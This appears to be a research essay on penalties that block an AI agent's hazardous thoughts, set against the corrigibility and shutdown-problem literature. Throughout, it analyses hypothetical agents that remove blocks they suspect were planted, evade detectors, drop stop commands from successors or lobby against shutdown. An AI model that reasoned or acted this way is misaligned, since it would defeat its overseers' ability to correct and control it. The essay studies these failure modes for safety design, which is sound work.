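A hazard penalty might be less conspicuous than the detector in the story because it subtracts a number instead of cutting a thought short. In the rule form, though, the procedure that selects computations assigns the simulation a value of −11, while the utility function assigns it +9. A monitor comparing the two would find a gap of 20 whenever the agent considered simulating the engineer and no gap when it considered a bridge. In the usual theory of metareasoning, the two values should agree, so a routine error check would flag the penalty. If the utility function counts the harm, both values are −11 and the check finds no discrepancy.

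Language models have some ability to notice interference with their own processing. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers inserted the internal pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, into a model's activity. When the location and strength of the insertion were suitable, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed it about 20% of the time, before it had affected their output. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model normally denied such insertions even though its internal activity contained clear signs of them. Its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9% after it read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, while false positives rose by only 0.6%.

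These experiments added thoughts, whereas a penalty or block prevents them. A missing thought may be harder to notice, because the model needs some idea of what should have been there. One test proposed in a forum discussion is to ask a model for the prime factors of 20 while blocking every mention of factors that aren't prime, so a model that divides 20 by 2 can't write "10". A weak model might write "12" and carry on to a wrong answer, while a stronger one might notice that something is stopping it and find another way to express the number.

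Models can also be wrong about their own restrictions. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, a version of Claude Opus 4.5 criticised its instructions for using the word "sycophancy" several times. The version testing it pointed out that the word didn't appear in them, and the first version admitted making the criticism up. An agent that trusted such impressions might "repair" a block that didn't exist.

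### Who installed the block

An agent that finds a block may wonder where it came from. A forum user called Lorec built an argument on this in *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation*, posted on 15 September 2024. In Lorec's scenario, an AI slightly smarter than its makers reads Vernor Vinge's story *True Names*, in which hackers hunt a bandit whose delayed messages suggest a source beyond Earth, and sees a resemblance to its own position. Humans can take one another's humanity more or less on faith because they are built alike, but the AI is built differently and has to verify what its makers are. When it finds that it can't think properly about distant superintelligences, it suspects that one of them installed the block while posing as its makers, and it removes the block to find out.

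Removing the block makes sense only if the AI's suspicion of tampering is strong enough to justify the risk. Suppose the AI previously gave tampering a probability of one in a million. If careful makers would install a block half the time and an adversary would always install one, finding the block raises the probability to about two in a million. Removal is then worthwhile only if the benefit of uncovering real tampering is at least 500,000 times the expected loss from thinking about hostile superintelligences when the block is genuine. Such a ratio seems implausible because both quantities concern the same disaster, in which a hostile mind controls the AI.

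An AI that started with a probability of one in ten would need G to be only 4.5 times L. Lorec's AI also believes it is morally obliged to get rid of the suspicion, and an agent that treated this as an absolute duty wouldn't weigh the odds at all. The argument therefore works best against an agent that is already very suspicious or that lets a remote possibility of betrayal outweigh everything else.

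It is also unclear how the adversary could have installed the block. A distant superintelligence can influence the AI only through the AI's own thoughts about it. If the block is older than the AI's ability to model such minds, no distant mind put it there, and the AI could check the block's age without thinking about the forbidden subject. The AI might be in a simulation whose owners forged the records of the block's age. But those owners would also control whatever the AI found after removing the block, so the AI still couldn't be sure who installed it.

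Builders could reduce the suspicion by documenting who installed the block, when and why, and how to confirm this with people or machines outside the AI. A monitoring process that found a stalled thought could check the record, find that the stall was intended, and leave it alone. This seems a good answer to the repair problem in *Deep Deceptiveness*. It is a weaker answer to Lorec, because an adversary able to install a block could presumably write a convincing explanation too.

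Documenting the penalty also has drawbacks. Explaining that distant superintelligences might blackmail the AI introduces the subject that the builders want it to avoid. A vague label, such as "excluded topic, ask before changing", reveals less but looks more suspicious. A precise description of what the detector flags would help a rule-form agent evade the detector.

Removing a block would be a poor way to test whether it is justified. If the agent runs the simulated engineer once to check the penalty, it incurs the expected harm of 20. It learns whether the engineer would accept the deadline, but not whether the engineer suffered, because the suffering doesn't appear in the output. With hostile minds, the experiment could corrupt the agent's judgement, and restoring the block afterwards wouldn't undo the damage. If an agent thought about a distant superintelligence and then reported that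 all was well, it might be right, or the superintelligence might have corrupted its judgement.

The agent could learn more safely by leaving the block on while reading its code and comparing that code with records the agent can't alter. This would show what the block does and perhaps when it was installed, but not whether the danger is real.

### A penalty on thinking about the penalty

Builders might try to prevent all this by extending the penalty to computations about deleting, weakening or investigating the penalty itself. Yudkowsky's idea of an epistemic exclusion seems similar, since an agent with a stable exclusion wouldn't want to model the excluded part of reality.

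A self-covering penalty would make a rule-form agent somewhat less likely to delete the penalty, because it discourages the agent from calculating what deletion is worth. But the extra penalty for examining the penalty has to exceed the expected gain from doing so. If the agent sees a 10% chance that the examination would lead to a gain of 895, the expected gain is 89.5, and an extra penalty of 20 wouldn't deter it. Estimating that gain already involves thinking about the penalty, so the builders would need a fixed procedure that rejects such thoughts before the agent estimates what they are worth.

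The protection would also have gaps. The monitor in *Deep Deceptiveness* investigates stalled thoughts without knowing that a restraint caused them. If its investigation also stalls, it has a second stall to investigate. A penalty that covers thoughts about itself could also be lost by accident. An agent that avoids every thought about the penalty can't check whether a successor it writes from scratch includes the penalty, or test whether the penalty works there.

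The most serious drawback of a self-covering penalty is that the agent can't correct errors. In the earlier example, a detector that could pick out the two hazardous simulations in a hundred would gain the agent 882, but the agent couldn't look for one. It also couldn't report a dangerous loophole. An agent that counts suffering in its utility function would be suspicious of an odd program that predicted the engineer perfectly, even after the detector had cleared it. That suspicion protects the engineer, but the penalty would suppress it because it is a thought about the detector's mistakes.

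Maintenance would suffer in the same way. If the agent changed how it represented other programs, someone would have to adapt the detector to the new format. People might manage this alone while the system was simple, but later they would probably need help from the agent, which couldn't even explain why it had refused a particular computation.

It would be hard for builders to penalise thoughts about evading the penalty while allowing thoughts about maintaining it, because finding a loophole in order to close it takes much the same reasoning as finding one in order to use it. Builders might do better to let the agent study the penalty and report faults to people, who would make any changes themselves. The agent would then know exactly what the penalty prevents it from gaining, so this arrangement depends on the agent being unable to edit the penalty or not wanting to.

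### What people do about temptation

Philosophers have asked a similar question about people who make resolutions. Someone might resolve to quit smoking and later come to believe that one last cigarette would be best. *Rational Resoluteness and Intrapersonal Disagreement* (2021) examines how it can still be rational to keep the resolution.

Richard Holton answers in *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009) that a resolution gives a person reason not to reopen the matter. A smoker who did reopen it might rationally decide to smoke, but it can still be rational not to reopen it. Liberman (2016), in *Reconsidering Resolutions*, explains that Holton sees a resolution as a pair of intentions, in this case an intention not to smoke and an intention not to let temptation change the first one.

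The main objection is that temptation can undermine the second intention as easily as the first. The smoker who wants a cigarette may also come to think that today is a good day to relax the rule against reconsidering. *Reconsidering Resolutions* develops this objection at length. The objection applies at least as strongly to a self-covering penalty, because the rule-form agent values neither the original penalty nor the extra one that protects it.

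Holton also believes that people have willpower, which Ferrero (2012) describes as an executive capacity in a review with the same title as Holton's book, *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*. A rule-form agent has something comparable, since its selection procedure can overrule its utility function. But the smoker made the resolution for reasons the smoker accepted, expecting temptation to distort later judgement. The agent's builders made its "resolution", and the agent isn't confused when it concludes that the penalty loses it 9 points each time, since that conclusion is correct by its own utility function.

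*Rational Resoluteness and Intrapersonal Disagreement* proposes instead that people stay resolute by attending to their disagreement with their own past judgements. This could help an agent keep a penalty on modelling distant superintelligences if it once judged such modelling dangerous and now judges it safe. The change might be a sign of corruption, so the earlier judgement deserves some weight. This approach would do little to preserve the rule form of a penalty on simulated suffering, because the agent never judged that penalty worthwhile.

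Under Edward McClennen's theory of *resolute choice*, the agent can reconsider as often as it likes. A resolute agent adopts the plan that looks best at the start and carries it out even if it would later prefer to do something else. Suppose a user will give the agent a job worth 30 only if the user correctly predicts that the agent will never simulate anyone. Once the agent has the job, simulating someone would gain it another 9. An ordinary agent would run the simulation, and the user predicts this and doesn't hire it. A resolute agent would keep to its plan of never simulating anyone, so it gets the job and the 30.

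Critics object that once the agent has the job, refusing to simulate loses it 9 and gains it nothing. They accept that an agent benefits from being one that keeps to its plans, but deny that this makes it rational to act against its present preferences. Even if McClennen is right, his theory supports only plans that the agent had reason to adopt. A rule-form agent with no such offer from a user would never have chosen the penalty, so it has no plan to be resolute about.

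### Early evidence from language models

In *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) looked for signs that language models might come to re-examine their own priorities. They started from the ability to abandon a plan that isn't working, which they call stepping back. An agent's plan forms a stack, with its most general goals at the top and its current task at the bottom. They propose that the agent should step back when planning again from some point on the stack, with everything it now knows, would change what it does next. Stepping back sooner wastes time working out the same plan again, and waiting longer wastes time on a plan the agent is going to abandon.

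The criterion applies to every level of the stack, so an agent that follows it leaves the penalty unexamined only where examining it would change nothing. Suppose "avoid hazardous computations" is near the top, and a rule-form agent is about to sign the safe contract. If reconsidering that item would lead the agent to simulate the engineer instead, then under the criterion it should reconsider. An agent that counts the harm would reach the same decision after reconsidering, so it should leave the item alone.

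Lucassen and colleagues therefore identified two risk factors: stepping back according to the criterion, and having preferences that the agent would change after examining them. They ran three experiments.

In one experiment, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 solved quadratic equations. The researchers told the models to try factoring first and switch to the quadratic formula only if necessary. They interrupted the solutions at regular intervals to ask whether a different approach would be better. A model that followed the criterion perfectly would answer yes when it was about to switch and no at all other times. GPT-4 became noticeably more likely to answer yes shortly before it switched, while GPT-3.5-turbo showed almost the opposite pattern. The researchers intended to use only equations that don't factor, but two of the printed examples do factor, including 2x² − 32x + 78 = 2(x − 13)(x − 3), so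 at least some of the switches were unnecessary.

Another experiment tested how well four models adapted to new information. Each model chose repeatedly among three levers with average payouts of 50, 100 and 150, and random variation made the best one harder to identify. None of the models settled reliably on the best lever. GPT-3.5-turbo did worst, and no version of GPT-4 consistently outperformed the others.

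The remaining experiment, which is the most relevant to a penalty, concerned cyclic preferences, in which an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Such an agent might pay a little for each swap and end up with what it started with. Lucassen and colleagues asked the two models to choose between pairs of cards from the game *Dominion*, using 50 random sets of six cards, and then asked them whether to remove each cycle that appeared. GPT-4 had far fewer cycles than GPT-3.5-turbo. It also chose to remove every cycle it was shown under all six wordings of the question, whereas GPT-3.5-turbo did not.

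Lucassen and colleagues suggest that more capable models may be more likely to abandon unstable preferences once they consider them explicitly. The evidence is thin, since it comes from two models and a card game. The researchers pointed out each cycle, so the experiment doesn't show that GPT-4 would have looked for one itself. Agreeing to remove a cycle is also different from removing it. Unlike a cycle, which is a plain inconsistency that most people would advise removing, a hazard penalty may be merely inconvenient. In the equation experiment, different wordings of the question about switching gave significantly different answers, and the researchers had to choose one arbitrarily.

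No direct replication seems to have appeared, but later work supports part of the result. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models choices between tasks and made them start on the ones they chose. When the tasks were questions to answer, more capable models had fewer cycles in their choices, with a correlation of −0.67. Some of that correlation came from weaker models that tended to pick whichever option was in a particular position. Without the models that did this most, the correlation was −0.60, and the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant. For occupational tasks, the same exclusion left a correlation of only −0.25, which could easily be due to chance.

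*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) points out that a model may switch between several consistent orderings, which could make its preferences look cyclic. If it sometimes ranks the options A, B, C and sometimes B, C, A, it can choose A over B on one occasion and C over A on another. It always prefers B to C, so its combined answers form a cycle. A model with fewer cycles might therefore have settled on one ordering without examining its preferences.

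*When LLMs Modify Themselves* provides some evidence that values can survive repeated self-revision. Two Claude models declared their prompts finished in all 18 of their runs, usually within a few rounds, while GPT-4o did so in only one of nine. One GPT-4o run continued for 101 rounds without finishing. Much of the wording changed from round to round, but the core values of honesty, clarity and curiosity remained. However, the models began with empty prompts and added these values themselves, so they had no imposed restriction to remove. The finding also concerns the text of the prompts, not the models' behavior.

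### Reconsidering only the small steps

The worry behind these experiments is that an AI may behave well only as long as it doesn't examine its values. Some researchers nevertheless consider this *unreflective alignment* a more promising aim than values that survive any amount of reflection. Builders may be unable to correct such values later, so they must get them right at the start. With unreflective alignment they can be less exact, but they have to prevent certain thoughts, in effect by penalising the AI for reconsidering its own values.

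Human behavior suggests that this is possible, at least at human levels of intelligence. People constantly change their minds about where to look for a light switch or how to prove a theorem, but much less often about the direction of their lives. In a forum discussion of unreflective alignment, one participant gave the example of a man who works as an accountant for the Nazis for 40 years and thinks only about accounting.

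The same participant suggested training AI to have this pattern, so that it would recover quickly from recent, low-level mistakes but not from mistakes far up its stack of goals. If it got stuck because of a bad high-level decision, people could restart it. This would waste some effort, but the AI would rarely reconsider why it was following human instructions.

Another participant replied that an AI unable to notice its earlier mistakes could never be more than moderately good at solving problems. Hard research involves repeated failure, and failure makes people question their larger plans. The restriction would have to hold after six months' work on an apparently impossible problem, even if the restriction was one of the things preventing a solution. The original proposer was about to answer that failures in alignment research had never made him question whether he should be doing it, but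 realised that they had. He still thought that builders might block reconsideration above a certain level, though they would have to catch more attempts.

The objection seems strong against a ban on reconsidering all high-level goals. A hazard penalty is much narrower, because the agent could still question every strategy, and even the choice of project, as long as it left the penalty alone. Whether it would leave the penalty alone probably depends on the work. An agent that repeatedly fails to design a better battery has little reason to suspect a penalty on simulating people, but if it repeatedly fails to predict what people will do, the penalty may be the obstacle, and the agent would soon discover this when it looked for the cause of its failures.

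## Making the agent want the penalty

An agent that wants its hazard penalty can reconsider it repeatedly and still keep it. Nobody has worked out how to make an agent want such a penalty, but researchers have worked since at least 2010 on the similar problem of keeping an agent from disabling its off-switch. A paperclip agent has a reason to disable the switch because it makes fewer paperclips if somebody switches it off. Similarly, a rule-form agent has a reason to delete a penalty that stops it from running useful simulations.

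### The shutdown problem

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) gave this problem its standard form. Under its definition, a corrigible agent must at least let its programmers alter it or turn it off, and must not manipulate or deceive them. It should repair broken safety measures or report them, and it must preserve the programmers' control over anything it builds.

Soares and colleagues think it generally fails to add penalties to the utility function for deceiving people, blocking the shutdown button or building agents that have no button. An agent that still gains by misleading its programmers will look for ways to do so that don't fit the definition of deception. Even if it never finds one, they argue, it was a mistake to build a machine that searches for one. Adding penalties is like trying to fix a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete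 with the heating coil.

They looked instead for a utility function that removes the motive. It has to combine a normal function N, which describes the agent's work, with a shutdown function S, which favours shutting down safely. They listed five requirements, and each has a rough counterpart for a hazard penalty:

| Requirement for a shutdown button | Counterpart for a hazard penalty |
|---|---|
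| The agent shuts down if somebody presses the button | The agent refuses any computation that the detector flags |
| It has no reason to prevent a press | It has no reason to prevent an alarm |
| It has no reason to cause a press | It has no reason to cause a false alarm |
| It has reason to build successors and subagents only if they also obey shutdown commands | It has reason to build them only if they also refuse flagged computations |
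| Otherwise it maximises N | Otherwise it thinks freely about its work |

The simplest combination uses N if nobody presses the button and S if somebody does. This fails unless the agent happens to expect the same utility from both. Suppose it expects 100 from normal operation and 40 from shutdown. It would give up almost 60 to avoid a press it knew was coming. If shutdown were worth 200, the agent would want a press, and if it couldn't reach the button itself, it might do something harmful to make the programmers press it.

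### Paying the agent to be indifferent

Stuart Armstrong suggested having the agent balance the two cases itself, an approach called *utility indifference*. In the version that Soares and colleagues analysed, the agent takes an action a, somebody presses the button or doesn't, and the agent then acts again. Its utility is N if nobody presses the button and S + f(a) if somebody does, where

f(a) = E[N | no press; a] − E[S | press; a]

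The first term adds the utility the agent would have expected without a press. The second subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. The agent therefore expects the same utility with or without a press and won't give up anything to change the chance of one. After a press it still shuts down, because f(a) is fixed by then and only S depends on what it does next.

But an indifferent agent doesn't preserve this behaviour in what it builds. Soares and colleagues imagine one that writes the software for the heavy machinery on a construction site. Suppose the project is worth 100, and giving the machines a stop command reduces that by 1. If somebody presses the button, S is 0 if the machines stop and −1,000 if they keep running. With the stop command, f(a) is 99 − 0 = 99, so the agent expects 99 whether or not anyone presses the button. Without it, f(a) is 100 + 1,000 = 1,100, which offsets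 the disaster, so the agent expects 100 either way and omits the stop command. Soares and colleagues proved that the agent would omit it however small the reduction in value and however large the disaster.

A hazard penalty with the same kind of compensation would have the same fault. Suppose a separate monitor can raise an alarm about the simulated engineer, and code inside the agent makes it obey the alarm. Without an alarm, the agent runs the simulation and expects 60 − 1 = 59. With an alarm, it signs the safe contract for 50 and receives 9 in compensation, which also totals 59, so it has no reason to silence the monitor.

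Now suppose the agent is writing a successor, and including the code that obeys alarms means giving up 1. A successor with the code brings 58 whether or not the alarm sounds. A successor without it would ignore the alarm and do harm of 1,000, but the compensation offsets that harm too, so the agent expects 59 and leaves the code out.

Indifference also distorts the agent's other choices. In an example from Soares and colleagues, a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and 0 if tails. The agent builds a small arm that presses the shutdown button after tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the agent expects 10 instead of 5. In the same way, an agent indifferent to alarms could sign the risky contract and arrange for an alarm to sound if the engineer refuses the deadline. It would value this plan at 70, although the risky contract is worth 45,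 and would prefer it to the safe contract.

Arbital's *Utility indifference* attributes a related fault in Armstrong's original proposal to the minus sign in front of S. An action that would make shutdown disastrous also increases the compensation by the same amount. The page recommends being suspicious of any formula that subtracts a utility function.

*Causal indifference*, a later repair that Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, seems more promising for preserving a penalty. Carey and Everitt (2023) describe it in *Human Control*. The agent considers what would happen if something outside the ordinary course of events set the button to "pressed" or to "not pressed". In a simple version, it gives the two cases equal weight. In the alarm example, a successor that obeys is worth (58 + 49)/2 = 53.5, and one that ignores alarms is worth (59 − 941)/2 = −441, so the agent would include the code.

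Carey and Everitt agree that causal indifference gives an agent reason to avoid building subagents that can't be shut down. But it gives the agent no incentive to keep people properly informed. An agent with a hazard monitor could keep obeying the monitor's alarms but leave it with a poor description of what a program does. Arbital adds that cutting the link between the button and its causes may lead the agent to misjudge the world it is in. As of 2023, Carey and Everitt knew of no algorithm that gave agents an incentive to accept correction in all the plausible toy examples.

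### How a penalty differs from a button

A shutdown button is outside the agent and seldom used, but a hazard penalty affects every decision to think, so the agent would have to calculate a new compensation each time. This is easy in the engineer example, because the agent can work out that the answer is worth 10 without simulating anyone. It may be much harder in the case of a distant superintelligence, because estimating what a line of thought would have been worth can mean starting to think it.

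People also can't supervise thoughts as they supervise a button. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent benefits its user, or at least does no harm on average, if it meets three conditions:

- It shuts down whenever the user asks.
- It ensures that the user asks whenever continuing would be worse than stopping.
- It can always shut down without leaving the user worse off on average than a neutral baseline.

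Carey and Everitt acknowledge that the second condition requires constant supervision, which may be impractical. Such supervision seems hopeless for hazardous computations, because a simulation could create and erase a person before anybody read the alarm. The third condition applies better to these computations. Carey and Everitt include it because an agent could otherwise avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. An agent with a hazard penalty might similarly pass up every chance to phone the engineer until refusing to run the simulation would ruin its user.

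The penalty is in one respect an easier problem than the button. Builders can't write into the agent's goals every reason they might have for pressing the button, because it exists to correct mistakes they haven't foreseen. But they already know they don't want simulations that suffer. If the utility function counts that suffering as bad, the agent needs no compensation and will want its successors to avoid causing it.

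The drawback of making the agent want the penalty is that it will keep a mistaken figure for the harm as firmly as a correct one. A design could therefore preserve the penalty without letting people correct it, or let people correct it but fail to preserve it.

### Directing, limiting and opposing

Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* generalises the point about the toaster into a rule that builders should never run a computation that is searching for a way to defeat them. If they don't want an AI to use the Internet, they should first try to build one that wouldn't use it even if it were connected. They can still leave it disconnected, just as a nuclear power station has a containment building, but the plan shouldn't depend on the disconnection.

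Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* distinguishes three ways to keep an AI from doing damage. A *directed* AI with Internet access uses it for good, because it wants to and understands enough to succeed. A *limited* AI doesn't use it, because its programmers haven't approved the Internet as a subject for it to think about. *Opposing* an AI means cutting its connection and shielding its processors, in the hope that it can't get out even if it wants to. The page recommends relying on direction and limitation, with opposition only as a backup.

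Builders intend a hazard penalty as a limit, but if the agent still wants the forbidden result, they end up opposing the agent. One way to tell whether it still wants the result is to imagine that the detector fails. A rule-form agent would then simulate the engineer, because it values the simulation at +9 and only the detector was stopping it. An agent whose utility function counts the suffering would still refuse if it recognised the danger. An agent with the own-computation form falls between these cases. It doesn't want to run the simulation itself, but it would willingly take the answer from a subagent, so the builders are still opposing it on the use of subagents.

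The principle seems even more important for hazardous computations than for an AI in a box. If a boxed AI searches for a way out and finds none, the search wastes some computing power. An agent searching for a way around its hazard penalty may test many programs that predict people, and one of those tests could itself be the harm the penalty was meant to prevent.

The principle is hard to follow, however. According to Arbital, an AI with a shutdown button must want the button to exist, want to suspend itself after a press, want the button to reflect the operators' decisions, and not want to influence those decisions. The alternative is for the AI not to think about the button at all, which is difficult because the best explanation of the world includes the button.

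Partial solutions replace one conflict with another. An AI that only wants a shutdown button to exist will still want nobody to press it. If it wants people to get their way about the button, it will want them to prefer not to press it. If it is willing to shut down but still wants its task done, it may build a subagent to finish it.

An agent with a hazard detector could go through the same stages. If it only wanted a detector to exist, it would want one that never raised an alarm. If it wanted the alarms to match its builders' opinions, it might try to persuade the builders that simulated people can't suffer. Arbital describes the general problem as open.

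### Thinking what one ought to think

Paul Christiano's alternative aims for an agent that doesn't want the forbidden result. In the comments on mindcrime at Arbital, he rejected the idea of an AI that comes up with a useful computation and then checks it against a ban. He reminded Yudkowsky of having said, "you just build the conscience, and that is the AI". On this view, an AI should choose its thoughts as it chooses its actions, by working out as well as it can what it ought to think.

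Such an agent might ask itself how to learn about the deadline in a decent way, and then phone the engineer. Christiano acknowledged that the approach requires the agent to be as good at judging its thinking as it is at guiding it. An agent that was brilliant at prediction but poor at ethics would have many bad thoughts that it didn't recognise as bad.

His post *Corrigibility* (2017), which shares its title with the earlier paper, proposes that the agent get its standards from its overseer. Christiano's *act-based* agent tries to satisfy the overseer's short-term preferences, including preferences about the agent itself. It turns off when the overseer presses the button because the overseer wants it to turn off then, so it needs no carefully balanced compensation. One version predicts how the overseer would answer the question "how happy would you be if I did this?" If the agent applied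 this question to its thoughts as well as its actions, it would keep a hazard penalty for as long as the overseer wanted it, and would accept any correction.

Christiano also argues that this kind of corrigibility would tend to repair itself. Agents usually build successors that share their preferences, mistakes included. But a corrigible agent wants its successors to share the *overseer's* preferences, even if it understands them imperfectly, because it knows the overseer would like that understanding to improve. If it had wrongly set the harm from a suffering simulation at 10, it would want its successor to find the right figure.

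Christiano describes corrigibility as a broad basin of attraction, so builders would only have to get close enough to it. He compares a series of AI systems to people walking along the bottom of a ravine instead of along a balance beam. He doesn't make this claim about an agent that is corrigible only because it thinks obedience serves long-term values it shares with the overseer. A small difference in values could make that agent and the overseer adversaries.

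On thoughts, Yudkowsky replied that the agent would start with an imperfect definition of a person, and its search for good predictions would favour any people the definition missed, perhaps even ordinary simulated people in disguise. Improving the definition would lead back to the circular problem the two had already argued over.

Christiano thought that an AI able to overpower humanity but unable to do this sort of reasoning would be catastrophic for other reasons. He also couldn't see a realistic approach to corrigibility that would leave mindcrime unsolved. Yudkowsky is still right that an agent can't avoid a harm it doesn't recognise. But his argument is weaker if the agent is trying to avoid simulating people, because it wouldn't treat the gap in its definition as permission.

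Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether corrigibility would survive an increase in intelligence. By Christiano's account, Yudkowsky wouldn't rely on a principle that people couldn't formalise and check, because an AI that seemed corrigible while it was less capable than humans might later interpret the principle in some extreme way. Christiano expected corrigibility to shape the AI's reasoning without the AI ever consulting it as an explicit principle. He admitted that unreliable learning could cause learned corrigibility to fail, and that corrigibility offered no protection against this.

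In December 2025, *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* developed this second disagreement with an analogy. Engineers who can test a cargo ship only on a lake will soon fix every leak they find there. Most of the difficulty is in predicting what ten years of wear and an ocean storm would do to the ship, which more tests on the lake won't show. For an AI, the equivalent of the storm comes after it has run large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about why it does what it does. Its builders may have fixed every fault they could see before then, but new ones could still appear. Training against a visible fault may also teach the AI only to pass the test.

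Some of the essay's examples of hidden faults apply closely to a hazard penalty. In one, a person behaves well by imagining what a mentor would say, but only on matters where the mentor seems to know more. As the person learns, the mentor becomes irrelevant. An AI might similarly defer to its overseer about simulated minds until it decided that it understood consciousness better than the overseer.

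The objection is especially strong for hazardous thoughts, because a simulation that suffers may give no visible sign that anything has gone wrong. Builders could still check whether an AI asks before it runs a program it has doubts about, but they couldn't easily find out whether it had failed to recognize a doubtful one. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* adds that training corrigibility will get harder as AIs become smarter, because the whole purpose of corrigibility is to hold in new situations and at new levels of ability.

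### A safety layer around the reward

Later researchers have tried to meet the 2015 requirements more directly. Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, keeps compensation but treats the agent's reward function as part of the world, so the agent can foresee losing it. Soares and colleagues analysed an agent whose utility function could never change, which Holtman thinks is partly why that agent had no incentive to preserve its shutdown behaviour.

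Holtman simulated an agent in charge of a car factory. Petrol cars earn it 2 each until people press a button to stop their production, and −2 each afterwards, while electric cars always earn 1. At each step, the agent can build ten cars, or build nine and lobby to change when the button is pressed. Without a correction, it lobbied for delay. With the correction, it didn't lobby at any of the five levels of lobbying power that Holtman compared. It also avoided altering its reward function in ways that would change its later behaviour. Holtman concludes that the design, with some further additions, meets all five requirements in a large set of possible worlds.

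The agent will still give up its corrigibility if offered enough in return. In one simulation, a magical cat offers it extra petrol cars if it removes the correction. It refuses four cars but accepts six, then starts lobbying. Holtman raised the number of cars needed to about 5,000 by adding a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function. However, a very large penalty might make the agent build defences against giant meteorites, or pay anyone who threatened to tamper with it.

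Holtman designed the safety layer to make the agent accept outside correction. To make the agent keep a hazard penalty as well, builders would have to count the harm in the reward both before and after the button press. The paper also briefly discusses harmful thinking, which is rare in this literature. Holtman's idealised agent works out every possible future, including futures full of virtual suffering, and Holtman suggests that a real design could examine those in less detail. Doing so wouldn't interfere with the safety layer, but the layer wouldn't ensure that it happens.

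### An agent that doesn't compare some outcomes

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes giving agents *incomplete* preferences. Someone choosing between two careers may prefer neither, and still prefer neither after one employer adds ten dollars to the salary. Thornley's agent would likewise have no preference between any two futures in which it runs for different lengths of time, but it would have ordinary preferences between futures of the same length. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. It should therefore have no reason to give anything up to delay or hasten its shutdown.

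The most serious doubt is whether these preferences would last in an agent that can redesign itself. Suppose that in half of its future situations the agent is about to have a short run worth 1, but could block the button and have a long run worth 9. In the other half it is about to have a long run worth 1, but could press the button early and have a short run worth 9. In either situation, it doesn't prefer one option to the other, because the two runs differ in length.

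In advance, though, the agent can compare policies. Every run, short or long, is worth 1 if it always leaves the button alone and 9 if it always interferes. Interfering is better at both lengths, so the agent would have a reason to build a successor that interferes. The example depends on opportunities of both kinds, which may be uncommon, but an agent that designs its own successors could look for them.

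Thornley's proposal concerns shutdown and wouldn't make an agent keep a penalty on thoughts. One could adapt it by giving the agent no preference between futures in which a detector sounds an alarm and futures in which no alarm sounds. The agent would then tolerate the detector but not value it, so it would tend to leave the detector out of the next version of its code.

### Corrigibility as the only goal

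Max Harms, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, blames the failures on the other goals that people combine with corrigibility. In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) propose an AI whose overriding aim is to help a chosen person, the *principal*, understand, correct and control it. The AI would protect itself only because it is the principal's tool, and a shutdown command would immediately override that. They suggest that an AI trained this way might try to become more corrigible, much as in Christiano's basin, but they want builders to train for corrigibility directly.

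In one of their examples, an AI finds a refrigerator door open, closes it, and tells the principal. A principal who wanted the food to get warm can still let that happen later, but if the door was open by accident, nobody can undo the spoiling. The same reasoning supports asking before running a simulation, since a principal who wants the engineer simulated can order it tomorrow but can't undo the suffering once it has happened.

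Such an AI would keep a hazard penalty for as long as its principal wanted one, and would let the principal correct it. It would also delete the penalty if the principal told it to, so only the principal's conscience would protect the simulated engineer. Making the penalty a second permanent goal to prevent this would mean giving up the idea of a single target. The penalty also conflicts with the AI's goal, because it discourages detailed models of people, and an AI that tries to empower somebody without manipulating them has good reason to model that person closely.

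Harms has found serious problems in his own work. His proposed formula for the power that the AI should give to its principal subtracted the value of a comparison case where the principal's actions matched the principal's real values. An AI could raise its score by making that case as terrible as possible, and that case is common, since people's actions usually do match their values. Arbital's warning about minus signs would have applied here too. Harms now also accepts much of the criticism of the basin. A small change to a mind might cause a large change in its corrigibility, and the next improvement might require a completely different design.

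The idea also lacks experimental support. Potham and Harms proposed training and testing models from 7 billion to over 70 billion parameters, but according to Wilbin's summary of an interview with Harms, essentially no empirical work has followed.

### Separate scores for safety

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) takes the opposite approach and gives the agent several goals in strict order of priority. The agent receives separate scores for deferring to people, keeping the off-switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. The weights are far enough apart that success at the task can't make up for violating the safety goals. Nayebi proves that in a single-round game, the best policy is always to wait for human approval, tell the truth and leave the switch alone.

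Builders could add a score for avoiding hazardous computations. But if that score outweighed all useful work, the agent might stop thinking altogether unless it treated everything the detector cleared as perfectly safe. Any extremely large penalty poses the same risk. The agent could wait for human approval before occasional actions, but doing so before every thought would be impractical.

Nayebi extends the result to agents that act over many rounds and create other agents. The theorem limits the chance of a violation when the scores are slightly wrong, but it defines creating an agent so that every new agent inherits the same values. For a hazard penalty, this definition would assume that the agent chooses to pass the penalty on, which is the point in doubt.

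The theorem's conditions are also very restrictive. Three safety margins must each exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and M is the sum of the four safety weights and the most the task can add. One of the margins can't exceed the smallest safety weight, and M is more than four times that weight. The margins can be large enough only if γ is below 1/9, so the agent must value a reward one round away at less than a ninth of the same reward now. Even then, one of the factors multiplying the error exceeds 7,000 after five rounds.

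Nayebi also proves that no program can determine, for every agent that somebody has tampered with, whether it will ever violate corrigibility. The proof uses an agent that does something forbidden only if some other program eventually stops, so a perfect checker would have to solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Nayebi shows that a checker can efficiently check a limited number of steps with a small chance of error. That may be good enough for a shutdown button, but not for a hazard penalty if the checker has to run those steps, because it could then carry out the dangerous reasoning itself.
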